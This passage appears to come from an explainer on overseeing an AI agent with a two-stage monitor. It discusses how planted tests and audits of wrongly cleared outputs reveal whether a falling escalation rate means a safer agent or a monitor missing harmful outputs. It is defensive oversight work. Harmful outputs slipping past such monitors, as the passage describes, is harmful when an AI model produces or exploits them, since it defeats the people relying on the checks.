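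Planted tests would reveal a broken monitor within hours, but only audits can show whether real harmful outputs are getting through more often. If the escalation rate has dropped because the agent has become safer, the estimated number of wrong clearances should stay level or fall, but it should rise if the first stage has started missing more harmful outputs. If audits usually find about five wrong clearances per round, an increase to seven could easily be chance, while an increase to 15 probably isn't. The lower escalation rate also means the reviewer has 50,000 fewer outputs to read per million, so the operator can use some of the time saved for extra audits until the cause is clear.
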